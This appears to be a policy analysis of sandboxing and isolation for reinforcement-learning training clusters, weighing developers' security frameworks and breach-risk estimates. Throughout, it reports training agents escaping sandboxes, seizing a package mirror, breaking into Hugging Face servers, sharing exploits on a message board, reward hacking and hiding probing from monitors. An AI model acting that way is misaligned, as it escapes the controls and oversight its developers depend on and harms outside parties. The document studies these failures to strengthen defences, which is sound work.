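The drawbacks of isolation would matter less if developers had already committed to it. Several have published commitments to protect their models more strongly as the models become more dangerous. One could argue that these commitments already require isolation, because a developer that promises to keep skilled intruders away from its weights has no reason to exempt an equally skilled model that it built. Whether this follows depends on which attackers the developers had in mind and whether the commitments apply during training or only from release.

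### RAND's five levels

Much of the vocabulary in developers' security commitments comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They rank a system by the strongest attacker it would probably defeat.

| Level | Attacker the system should resist |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
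| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | routine operations by the most capable state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | the same organizations' top-priority operations |

*Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, summarizes levels 1, 3 and 5 in much the same way. Even the top level, SL5, offers no guarantee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for data centres, claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" attackers whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art.

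The RAND team identified 38 distinct methods of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. To prevent theft, Nevo and colleagues recommend that developers keep the weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces through which programs use the weights. To defend against the strongest attackers, they also recommend limiting outgoing bandwidth and using completely isolated networks for training.

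An isolated network of this kind surrounds the whole training operation, which makes it much harder for a spy to get in or for a model to send weights out. But if the sandboxes are inside the same network, the isolation doesn't stop the policy from altering or destroying the checkpoints. OpenAI's later decision to cut its entire cluster off from the internet has the same limit, so OpenAI also needs the sandboxes and virtual machines inside the cluster.

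RAND's work does consider AI as a threat, but mainly as a tool for human attackers on the outside. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo names state hackers and less-resourced adversaries whom AI models will increasingly empower.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the approach from weights to the techniques and design knowledge behind them. It lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge, and a person can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. This complicates the case for narrow outgoing links. Over a link sized for transcripts, at half a megabyte a second, a large model might take weeks to leak, but a 100-kilobyte description of a training method could leak in a fifth of a second. A model in training that can read the training code could therefore leak valuable information despite bandwidth limits.

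### Where a model in training fits on the scale

A policy in training most closely resembles a human insider, which would put it at SL3, but the comparison is only partial. A human insider usually has broader permissions than a policy in a sandbox, and knows what is worth taking. A policy may have only a credential for installing packages, but it can run as thousands of copies, background checks can't screen it, and fear of prosecution doesn't deter it. The developer can also do things to a model that an employer can't do to staff, such as read its reasoning, test it many times with decoys, and return it to an earlier version.

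A more serious problem is that a model's code starts inside some of the barriers an outsider has to get past. Suppose those barriers are a staff login, the company network, the cluster's internal network and the permissions on the storage server, and that each fails independently one time in ten. An outsider succeeds one time in 10,000. Code the model runs in a sandbox is already past the first two barriers, so it succeeds one time in 100. The numbers are invented, but a developer that earns its security rating mostly by keeping outsiders off its network can easily be much weaker against its own model than the rating suggests.

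The scale also measures only protection against theft of the weights, and a policy that forges a reward or corrupts a checkpoint may never try to copy anything. A developer could still use the scale to identify which human attacker the policy now matches in skill. The developer would then have to assess separately whether the checkpoints would be safe from an attacker of that skill who started with a command line in a sandbox, because an SL rating alone doesn't show this.

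### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) counts the model as a possible attacker. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and sets different duties for each. The duties for cybersecurity are as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
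| Security controls | during development | during development |
| Safeguards against misuse | before external release | during development as well |
| Safeguards against the model's own actions | before large-scale internal deployment | during development as well |
| If OpenAI has no adequate standard | not specified | halt further development until it has one |

OpenAI describes risks similar to those raised by shared training clusters. At the High level, it warns that a model able to act autonomously for long periods might bypass sandboxes or monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. At the Critical level, it lists its own infrastructure among the systems a model might hack.

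The High column requires safeguards against the model's own actions at large-scale internal deployment, but it is unclear whether a training run or an evaluation counts as deployment. A model producing millions of rollouts in training is running at large scale, but nobody is using it for work. OpenAI can, at its discretion, cover a checkpoint during development if it expects severe risk.

The security controls have no such gap, and they already covered much of what went wrong in July 2026. For every High model, OpenAI promised workload isolation, network segmentation, access limited to what each job needs, consistent patching of known flaws, and round-the-clock staff to respond to alarms. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Yet many workloads shared one credential for the package mirror, a kernel went unpatched for weeks after its flaw became public, and staff let a run continue after an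 alert. These lapses are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promises, and the July attacks seem to reflect a failure to fully carry out existing commitments more than the lack of one.

Nor does the framework oblige OpenAI to rely on isolation when the attacker is the model. OpenAI can show that a dangerous model is safe by establishing one or more of five claims:

- the model cannot act autonomously
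- it has good values
- it follows instructions
- oversight catches harmful actions in time
- the system's design denies it the means to do harm

Only the last is about sandboxes and permissions. A developer with strong evidence for the fourth could in principle keep more of its infrastructure shared. For the fifth, OpenAI suggests "canary evaluations", in which the model attacks simpler and weaker versions of the real barriers. If the model can't break through those, the real ones are probably strong enough for now. This test would suit a training run well, because the developer could repeat it at each checkpoint and would see the model break through the weaker barriers before the real ones were in danger.

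The framework also sets its threshold for harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that mined cryptocurrency or ruined a month of training would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI has commercial reasons to prevent such losses, but its formal commitment concerns them only as steps towards harm on the larger scale.

### What OpenAI required for Astra

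OpenAI first had to apply the Critical column in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI tightened its rules for internal work without waiting for a firm finding. The rules now included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, sandboxed execution, and encryption and other protection for the weights. Monitors would check Astra's written reasoning whenever it ran as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and could call in a security team to interrupt it. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet these rules.

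The post of 18 August on pacing development made the rules more specific. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay in place even when nobody needs them. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first, while a significant number of other Astra workloads stayed paused.

Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covered. In the earlier example, where generation makes up 70% of the work in a training step, that would add 14% to the computing for the whole run. This is well above the rough estimates for microVMs and duplicate services, so a developer cannot assume that monitoring a model adds less overhead than isolating it.

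In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical because of the exploits it had built in testing, having earlier said it "cannot rule out" that level. OpenAI said severe harm could come from a malicious person using the model or from the model acting without authorization, and that the second could happen during internal development as well as after release. When Astra launched, OpenAI's *Safety overview* again listed stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption among the protections for internal work. Encryption protects a stored copy, but a server has to decrypt the weights before it can generate text with them, so encryption helps less against an intruder on that server.

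The measures that OpenAI announced in August and September cover the sandboxes, the network, the shared services and the monitors. Judging by the known attacks, those are also the parts to protect. None of the measures concerns whether generation and gradient updates share GPUs.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls despite the August pauses. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified a sufficient standard, and it does not bar OpenAI from doing so in a blog post within days. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting it in mid-August. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra under the old definitions, and no new version of the framework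 appears to have followed by November. OpenAI probably complied with the halt rule as written, but the episode suggests that the rule restrains a developer less than it appears to.

By November, OpenAI had a fuller procedure, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company relies on sandboxing and monitoring most heavily during the research stage, because that is when it is least sure the model is aligned. The older practice was to save the strictest checks for release.

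### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic once made the broadest promise about training. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The security standard Anthropic then applied to its most dangerous models covered criminal groups and ordinary insiders. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state hackers who specifically target the company. A capable model that has learned to navigate its training cluster somewhat resembles a sophisticated insider, so even this earlier commitment might not have covered it.

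Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The new structure separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, security is now one of several areas in which Anthropic sets public goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, with provisions for outside review. It no longer promises to pause development for lack of safeguards if it has no significant lead over a competitor.

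A public goal is easier to revise than a fixed threshold, and missing the goal does not stop a training run. The outside reviews could partly compensate for these weaknesses if the reviewers examine how the company trains its models as well as how it releases them. Security in practice may also be stricter than the policy requires, as Anthropic's reported limits on its newest models' internet access suggest.

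The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" as triggers. These are the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. For most of them, the framework recommends a degree of protection against weight theft, expressed on RAND's scale. It covers the model as an adversary in a separate part, on models that reason well enough to undermine human control, where its main proposal is automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. The framework's safety reviews concern external launches and some large-scale internal use more than training. A developer that followed it could have strong protection against theft and good monitoring of its models without checking whether that protection would also work against the models themselves.

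Other developers' policies also vary, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds some shared features. These include commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before safeguards are in place, and evaluation schedules that may cover training as well as release. Both would help if a model became dangerous partway through a training run, provided the developer's list of dangers includes an attack on its own cluster.

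### The EU code and what is binding

The European Union's code comes closest to treating a model as an insider. In its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer can comply with part of the AI Act. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that developers have to specify which attackers their protections should stop, insiders included. The code then lists four measures against insiders:

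1. background checks on people who could read or alter unreleased weights
2. training staff to recognize and report insider threats
3. sandboxes around models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out
4. checks of the training data for tampering

The third measure applies to the model itself and covers unreleased weights, so it is relevant during training. But it too concerns theft, and "sandbox" can mean anything from a container with a shared kernel to a virtual machine on a separate host. The fourth measure might cover more than its drafters intended. In reinforcement learning, transcripts and rewards are training data, so a developer could reasonably read the measure as a duty to look for forged rewards.

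The code is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs on the Future of Life Institute website and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). But the Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models are binding and in force, so a developer that doesn't follow the code has to show by other means that it complies. For the most capable models, the Act requires adequate cybersecurity protection, which is much vaguer than what the code requires.

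The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, addresses both this code and a Californian law. In its entry on insider threats, OpenAI describes staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity, and states that model execution "is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". This may have been literally true, since the sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the protection had failed at least two days before publication, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package mirror.

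That sentence may matter more legally than anything in the Preparedness Framework, because California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under its law. However, the document containing it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. A model that breaks out of its sandbox during training seems to fit that description, but nobody appears to have tested this in court.

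### Does a promise to stop outsiders imply separation?

A developer promises to protect its weights from an attacker of a certain skill. The model it is training has that skill by the end of the run. The model also starts closer to the weights than any outsider, because the developer runs the model's code inside the cluster. To keep its promise, the developer therefore needs barriers between the sandbox and the weights that can stop such an attacker without help from the outer defences.

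This is a good argument for isolating the place where the model's code runs. It would be inconsistent to spend heavily on keeping a skilled hacker off the company network and then give an equally skilled program an account on it. But the argument only supports barriers, and doesn't show that generation and gradient updates need separate processors. The small installation with a narrow credential and a strict network rule could keep the promise on shared GPUs, while the one with a second GPU machine and an open network would break it.

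How much this argument requires also depends on what the developer promised. A developer whose commitment excludes sophisticated insiders can reply that it never promised to stop an attacker who starts inside. A promise to resist only amateurs requires very little of a developer training a small model. A promise to resist the best state hackers (SL5) would come close to requiring separate hosts for any policy of similar skill. It would be difficult to argue that a virtual machine on a training host meets SL5, because OpenAI's agents escaped from virtual machines in the exercises it disclosed in October.

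Developers can reasonably reply that they committed to outcomes, not to a particular design. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that under the EU code, the appropriate security measures depend on the security goal the developer has specified. OpenAI likewise calls its lists of safeguards against misuse and misalignment illustrative. The record of attacks supports this approach. A rule written in 2025 that required separate GPU pools would have cost money and blocked none of the known attacks. OpenAI's sandboxes would have complied with a rule against direct internet access in June, while agents were taking over the mirror.

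When a developer promises an outcome, someone has to check that it has been achieved, and that is still mostly the developer. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, but the company's leadership appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI commits to regular outside audits of its security controls, but it brings in outsiders to test a model's capabilities or safeguards only when it decides this is necessary and suitable testers are available. It may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided it announces the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

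The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with taking the model's own misconduct seriously during internal use, but objects that the company never states how sure it has to be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is strong for training infrastructure, where OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A developer could claim to have kept that promise whether it accepted a 1 in 100 chance per run that a policy reaches the checkpoints or insisted on 1 in 10,000, and the stricter limit would probably require a very different cluster.

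## At what capability level separation stops being optional

A developer that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of a breach per training run still has to work out how much risk that allows per rollout. That figure is far too small to measure, so the decision has to rest on rough estimates.

### Ten million small chances

Suppose each rollout has probability p of a successful breach, meaning that the policy reaches something the developer meant to protect. If N rollouts are independent, then

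chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a one in 100 million chance of attacking in each rollout, the chance of at least one attack in a run of 10 million rollouts is about 9.5%. If the chance per rollout is one in a million, the chance over the run is 99.995%. To keep the chance over the run at 1%, the developer would need a chance per rollout of about one in a billion.

Testing can't establish figures like these. After n attempts without a breach, a developer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that p is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million failed attempts, thirty times as many as the run contains. In practice, the developer estimates p by judging whether the infrastructure has a flaw that this policy could find.

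Uncertainty about p adds a lot of risk. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that p is one in a billion and a 10% chance that it is one in a million. The more likely value gives a 1% chance of a breach, but the average over both is about 11%, nearly all of it from the less likely value. A developer that used only the more likely value would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

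### Why rollouts are not independent

All the rollouts in a run face the same infrastructure, so breaches tend to cluster. In the last example, p averages about one in 10 million, and putting that average into the formula would give a 64% chance of at least one breach. The real chance is 11%. Most likely there are no breaches, but if the flaw exists, the developer should expect about ten.

Training also changes p. Rewarding a successful breach makes later ones more likely. Training also raises the chance of a first breach when it rewards steps that fall short of one, such as taking over the task's own environment. OpenAI's training rewarded probing of this kind, and the probing increased.

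*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured how quickly a rare behaviour becomes common during training. It recorded 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models on programming puzzles with loopholes, totalling more than 19.3 million rollouts, and noted the first step in each run at which at least half the rollouts cheated. Some models that rarely cheated at the start found the loophole and quickly came to rely on it, while others with a higher starting rate took longer. Models reached this point sooner when more rollouts were generated per puzzle, so a larger N can raise p as well as the number of attempts. Cheating a grader is far easier than attacking a cluster, so these results are weak evidence of how large p is for a breach.

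Even a single rollout may contain many linked attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on series of text games that they could win by cheating. Three models often needed several games to discover the cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each model played only 20 series and two other models never cheated.

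Agents can also pass discoveries to each other. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 8 July. More than 50 found the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results others could use, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. An agent that joined late therefore probably had a much higher p than the one that started the board. Removing services that sandboxes can write to would lower the risk by closing a route and making the rollouts more independent.

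### When isolation pays

A developer should pay for isolation when

(chance of a breach without it − chance with it) × loss from a breach > cost of the isolation

Suppose a training run has 10 million rollouts and a p of one in 100 million, and that isolation costs $5 million and cuts p by a factor of ten. The chance of a breach then falls from 9.5% to 1%. Isolation is worth its cost if a breach would cost more than about $59 million, which is $5 million divided by the reduction of 8.5 percentage points.

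| Change to the hypothetical case | Chance without isolation | Chance with isolation | Pays if a breach costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 1% | $59 million |
| Isolation costs $1 million | 9.5% | 1% | $12 million |
| Isolation costs $20 million | 9.5% | 1% | $235 million |
| Isolation only halves p | 9.5% | 4.9% | $108 million |
| Isolation never fails | 9.5% | 0% | $53 million |
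| 1 million rollouts | 1% | 0.1% | $560 million |
| p is one in 10 million | 63% | 9.5% | $9 million |
| p is one in a million | 99.995% | 63% | $14 million |
| p is one in 100,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | $110 billion |

At these odds, a perfect barrier is hardly more worthwhile than one that stops nine breaches in ten. As the policy gets stronger and p rises, isolation at first becomes more worthwhile, because there is more risk to remove. Beyond a few expected breaches per run, the same barrier will probably fail anyway, so it achieves little. The last row exaggerates this because the rule counts only the first breach, and reducing a hundred breaches to ten would still help. Still, a barrier that was worthwhile for one model can be nearly useless for its successor, and the developer then needs a much stronger barrier or a different run.

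The loss from an attack is harder to estimate than the cost of separation, though the downtime part of it is easy. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. At $5.28 an hour, a GPU that stands idle for that long costs about $1,400, so the pause would cost $59 million for a developer with about 42,000 GPUs. A developer with 3,000 GPUs would lose about $4.2 million, so most of a $59 million loss would have to come from something other than downtime.

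The cost of a corrupted model is hard to estimate, partly because the developer may not know that it is corrupted. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, points out that a developer can correct an inflated test score by tightening the test, but has to retrain a policy that has learned to fetch answers. Retraining is therefore the minimum cost if someone notices the corruption. If nobody does, the fault reaches customers, and perhaps other models trained on the corrupted model's output.

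The rule should also count harm to outsiders. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios, but unless a court or regulator intervenes, a developer may never pay for most of the harm it causes others. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on isolation.

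Rare disasters can outweigh everything else in this calculation. If one breach in 1,000 led to $100 billion of damage, that alone would add $100 million to the expected loss per breach, more than the $59 million break-even figure in the example. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the rule is probably most useful in reverse. The developer works out the break-even figure and asks whether it could defend the claim that a breach would cost less. For a frontier run with tools, it would be hard to defend the claim that a breach would cost less than $59 million.

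### Four possible triggers

Nobody can redo this calculation with any precision at every checkpoint, so a developer needs a simpler trigger for strengthening its isolation.

| Trigger | Lead time | False alarms | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a cyber evaluation | weeks or months, if the developer tests checkpoints | some, since a capable model may never attack | moderate: a model can underperform, and a developer can test with a small budget |
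| The developer's own threshold | possibly none | few | easy: the developer writes the definition and judges the result |
| First observed probing | from two months to nothing | many | moderate: a policy can learn to hide it, and staff can explain it away |
| Presence of code execution | the whole run | very many, since it covers every weak coding model | hard, unless the developer overlooks a grader that runs the output |

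An evaluation covers only the failures people thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. A low score early in a training run is also weak evidence of how the model will behave at the end, if breaking out spreads through training as cheating did in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

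Developers set their own thresholds high, which produces few false alarms, but a threshold is of limited use if models break out before any model has reached it. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have a Critical level of cyber capability, six weeks after agents running other models had taken control of its package mirror. The comparison is a little unfair because Astra took no part in that attack. OpenAI has since set a lower bar for monitoring, which it requires whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Basing the requirement on both tool use and capability seems sensible, but even this bar is set at the level of a model that had already taken part in the Hugging Face break-in.

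Using observed probing as the trigger for separation could have given OpenAI a long warning. The first known attack on the mirror came on 8 May, 18 days before agents reached the internet through it and 64 days before they first broke into Hugging Face. But an internal team noticed the activity only around 26 May, after the attack on the mirror had succeeded. The trigger therefore gives advance warning only if someone is watching closely enough to notice an attempt before one succeeds.

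Probing also causes false alarms, because developers often want agents to look for shortcuts. OpenAI plans to match its response to the severity of the behaviour, from immediate containment to changes before the next run, which should make false alarms less disruptive. It is disputed whether a policy would learn to hide its probing. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident were highly explicit about deception in their written reasoning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that smaller models often hid or disguised cheating in their reasoning when the prompt discouraged it. A developer that penalizes the probing its monitors catch may therefore gradually teach the model to hide it, and so lose the warning.

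Code execution is the only one of these triggers that applies before the model has done anything, so it is a good reason to adopt cheap protections. But it doesn't distinguish a tiny model that solves beginners' exercises from Astra, which makes it a poor reason to adopt expensive ones. The best trigger for expensive protections is probably an evaluation against a copy of the developer's own sandbox, repeated during the run. Any serious probing by the model would be grounds to stop and move to stronger isolation at once.

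### Four tiers of policy

The tiers below are an inference from the known attacks, the capability tests and the measured overheads. No developer or regulator has adopted them.

| Tier | Sharing that remains defensible | Sharing that does not |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, and nothing executes the output | GPUs, hosts and services, among runs of the same kind | storage or logins in common with runs that execute output |
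| Tools, with a weak policy | GPUs; hosts, using patched containers; a read-only package service | open internet access; credentials that work elsewhere; services that sandboxes can write to |
| Tools, with a policy that exploits known flaws | GPUs for one run's generation and updates; read-only services on a separate copy | hosts, kernels or a control plane in common with training |
| Tools, with a policy that finds new flaws | GPUs for one run's generation and updates | any service that other workloads use; sandbox hosts in common with other runs; the live internet |

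Separating tool execution from training stops being optional when the policy can exploit known flaws. Such a policy needs only one unpatched machine, and a large cluster often has one. A weaker policy depends on simple mistakes, which the developer can look for. No capability tier requires separate GPUs for generation and weight updates, because none of the known attacks went through the GPUs.

*Arctic-SWE* shows how a developer can protect against a weak policy with little effort. The network blocks outgoing connections by default, except for a tunnel to the trainer and a package service restricted to the sandboxes. As each sandbox starts, it tries to contact the cloud provider's metadata service, which can issue credentials. If the service responds, the rollout fails immediately. A similar check that tried to reach a public website would probably have caught the fault in Irregular's test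 environment.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents, assumes that the policy will use any capability the environment exposes. An agent can rewrite almost any file in its sandbox, including the tools that a security check would use. Fingerprinting those tools doesn't help, because other tools in the same sandbox compute the fingerprint. The system therefore keeps reference answers and logs outside the sandbox, and sends hidden tests in only when it grades a submission. These precautions suit every capability tier in which the model has tools.

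If a policy can find new flaws, the developer should assume that virtual machines can fail. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) proposes pairing the agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all its network and storage traffic. The processor isolates the two machines from each other and from the host. The design requires changes to the processor's firmware and to both kernels, so most developers couldn't adopt it soon. OpenAI's current setup falls slightly short of the top tier because it keeps some outside connections. According to Exame, OpenAI considers its protections sufficient but admits that future models may find other gaps.

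At the top tier, developers should also build training environments on infrastructure separate from the training runs. Huang and colleagues describe agents at DeepSeek that build environments on the same infrastructure where other agents later train, and note the need to stop information leaking from one stage to the other. A policy that finds new flaws could leave a message or an escape route for agents trained later.

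A developer could assign a tier by having the current checkpoint attack two copies of its sandbox, one fully patched and one with recent public flaws left open. A single successful attack should count, even if the average success rate is low. Isolation has to match the tier the model will reach by the end of the run, so a cautious developer would start one tier above the test result and have the next tier's machines ready before the run begins.

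Forecasting might eventually make this less crude. Deng and colleagues used only ten runs of a smaller model to predict when cheating would take over in a larger one, with a median error of 11.3%. But they knew the loopholes and drew on the same set of puzzles, which isn't possible for a flaw that nobody has found.

### Are monitoring and better tasks cheaper?

The best evidence that monitoring could replace isolation is OpenAI's test on recordings of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring, run on those recordings, raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

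The September escape was a live test, and it went less well. A person began to review the alert three minutes after it came in, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. In November, OpenAI announced a control that stops research workloads from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens only the last step, since staff still have to see the alert and decide. In September, it took up to 18 minutes for the alert to arrive and the review to begin. In that time, a connection that carries one gigabyte a second could send out a one-terabyte model, while a link limited to half a megabyte a second would leak about half a gigabyte. Monitoring can therefore protect the weights if isolation has already made the way out slow. Monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing as the workloads it covers, so it isn't clearly cheaper than isolation.

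Improving tasks and instructions takes little effort. Deng and colleagues found an order of puzzles that let a model train 96.6% longer before cheating took over. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports that prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating in all four models tested but did not prevent it. A delay may be enough if the training run ends before cheating takes over.

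But the number of rollouts limits what such measures can achieve. If they cut p a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 100 million, a run of 10 million rollouts would still have a 9.5% chance of a breach. In the hypothetical case, the same cut would raise the loss at which isolation is worth its cost from $14 million to $59 million. Developers should therefore take the cheap measures first, which will sometimes make expensive isolation unnecessary. The objection is weakest for a frontier run, where a breach would probably cost more than $59 million.

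### Developers that cannot pay

For weak policies, most of the protection costs very little. *LEGO-RL* runs each attempt in its own sandbox on Docker, Kubernetes or a rented container service through one interface, so a small team can move sandboxes off its training machine without building a second cluster. Yet *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of risks during training, found several open-source projects for reinforcement learning on code that use no sandbox. It adds that developers may deliberately relax restrictions to make tools work. Money is probably not the main obstacle in such cases.

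Small runs also carry less risk. With 100,000 rollouts and a p of one in 10 million, the chance of a breach is 1%. Spending $5,000 on isolation that cut this to 0.1% would be worthwhile if a breach cost more than about $560,000. A university group could reasonably doubt that its losses would be that large and use only the free measures.

Developers can also run the model's code on rented machines, which have no route to the developers' weights. The July incident provides some evidence that a good provider's barriers hold. OpenAI's agents took over a customer's container on the cloud service Modal, but they got in through an application that the customer had left open to anyone. OpenAI reports that Modal confirmed the platform's isolation was not compromised.

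A small developer that continues training a strong open-weight model may end up in the top tier without the budget for the isolation it requires. The model can harm outsiders as much as it could from a large company's cluster, so a small budget doesn't justify letting it share hosts with the training infrastructure. The developer could train the model without tools or rent isolated hosts for the length of the run. If it can do neither, it should start from a weaker model.
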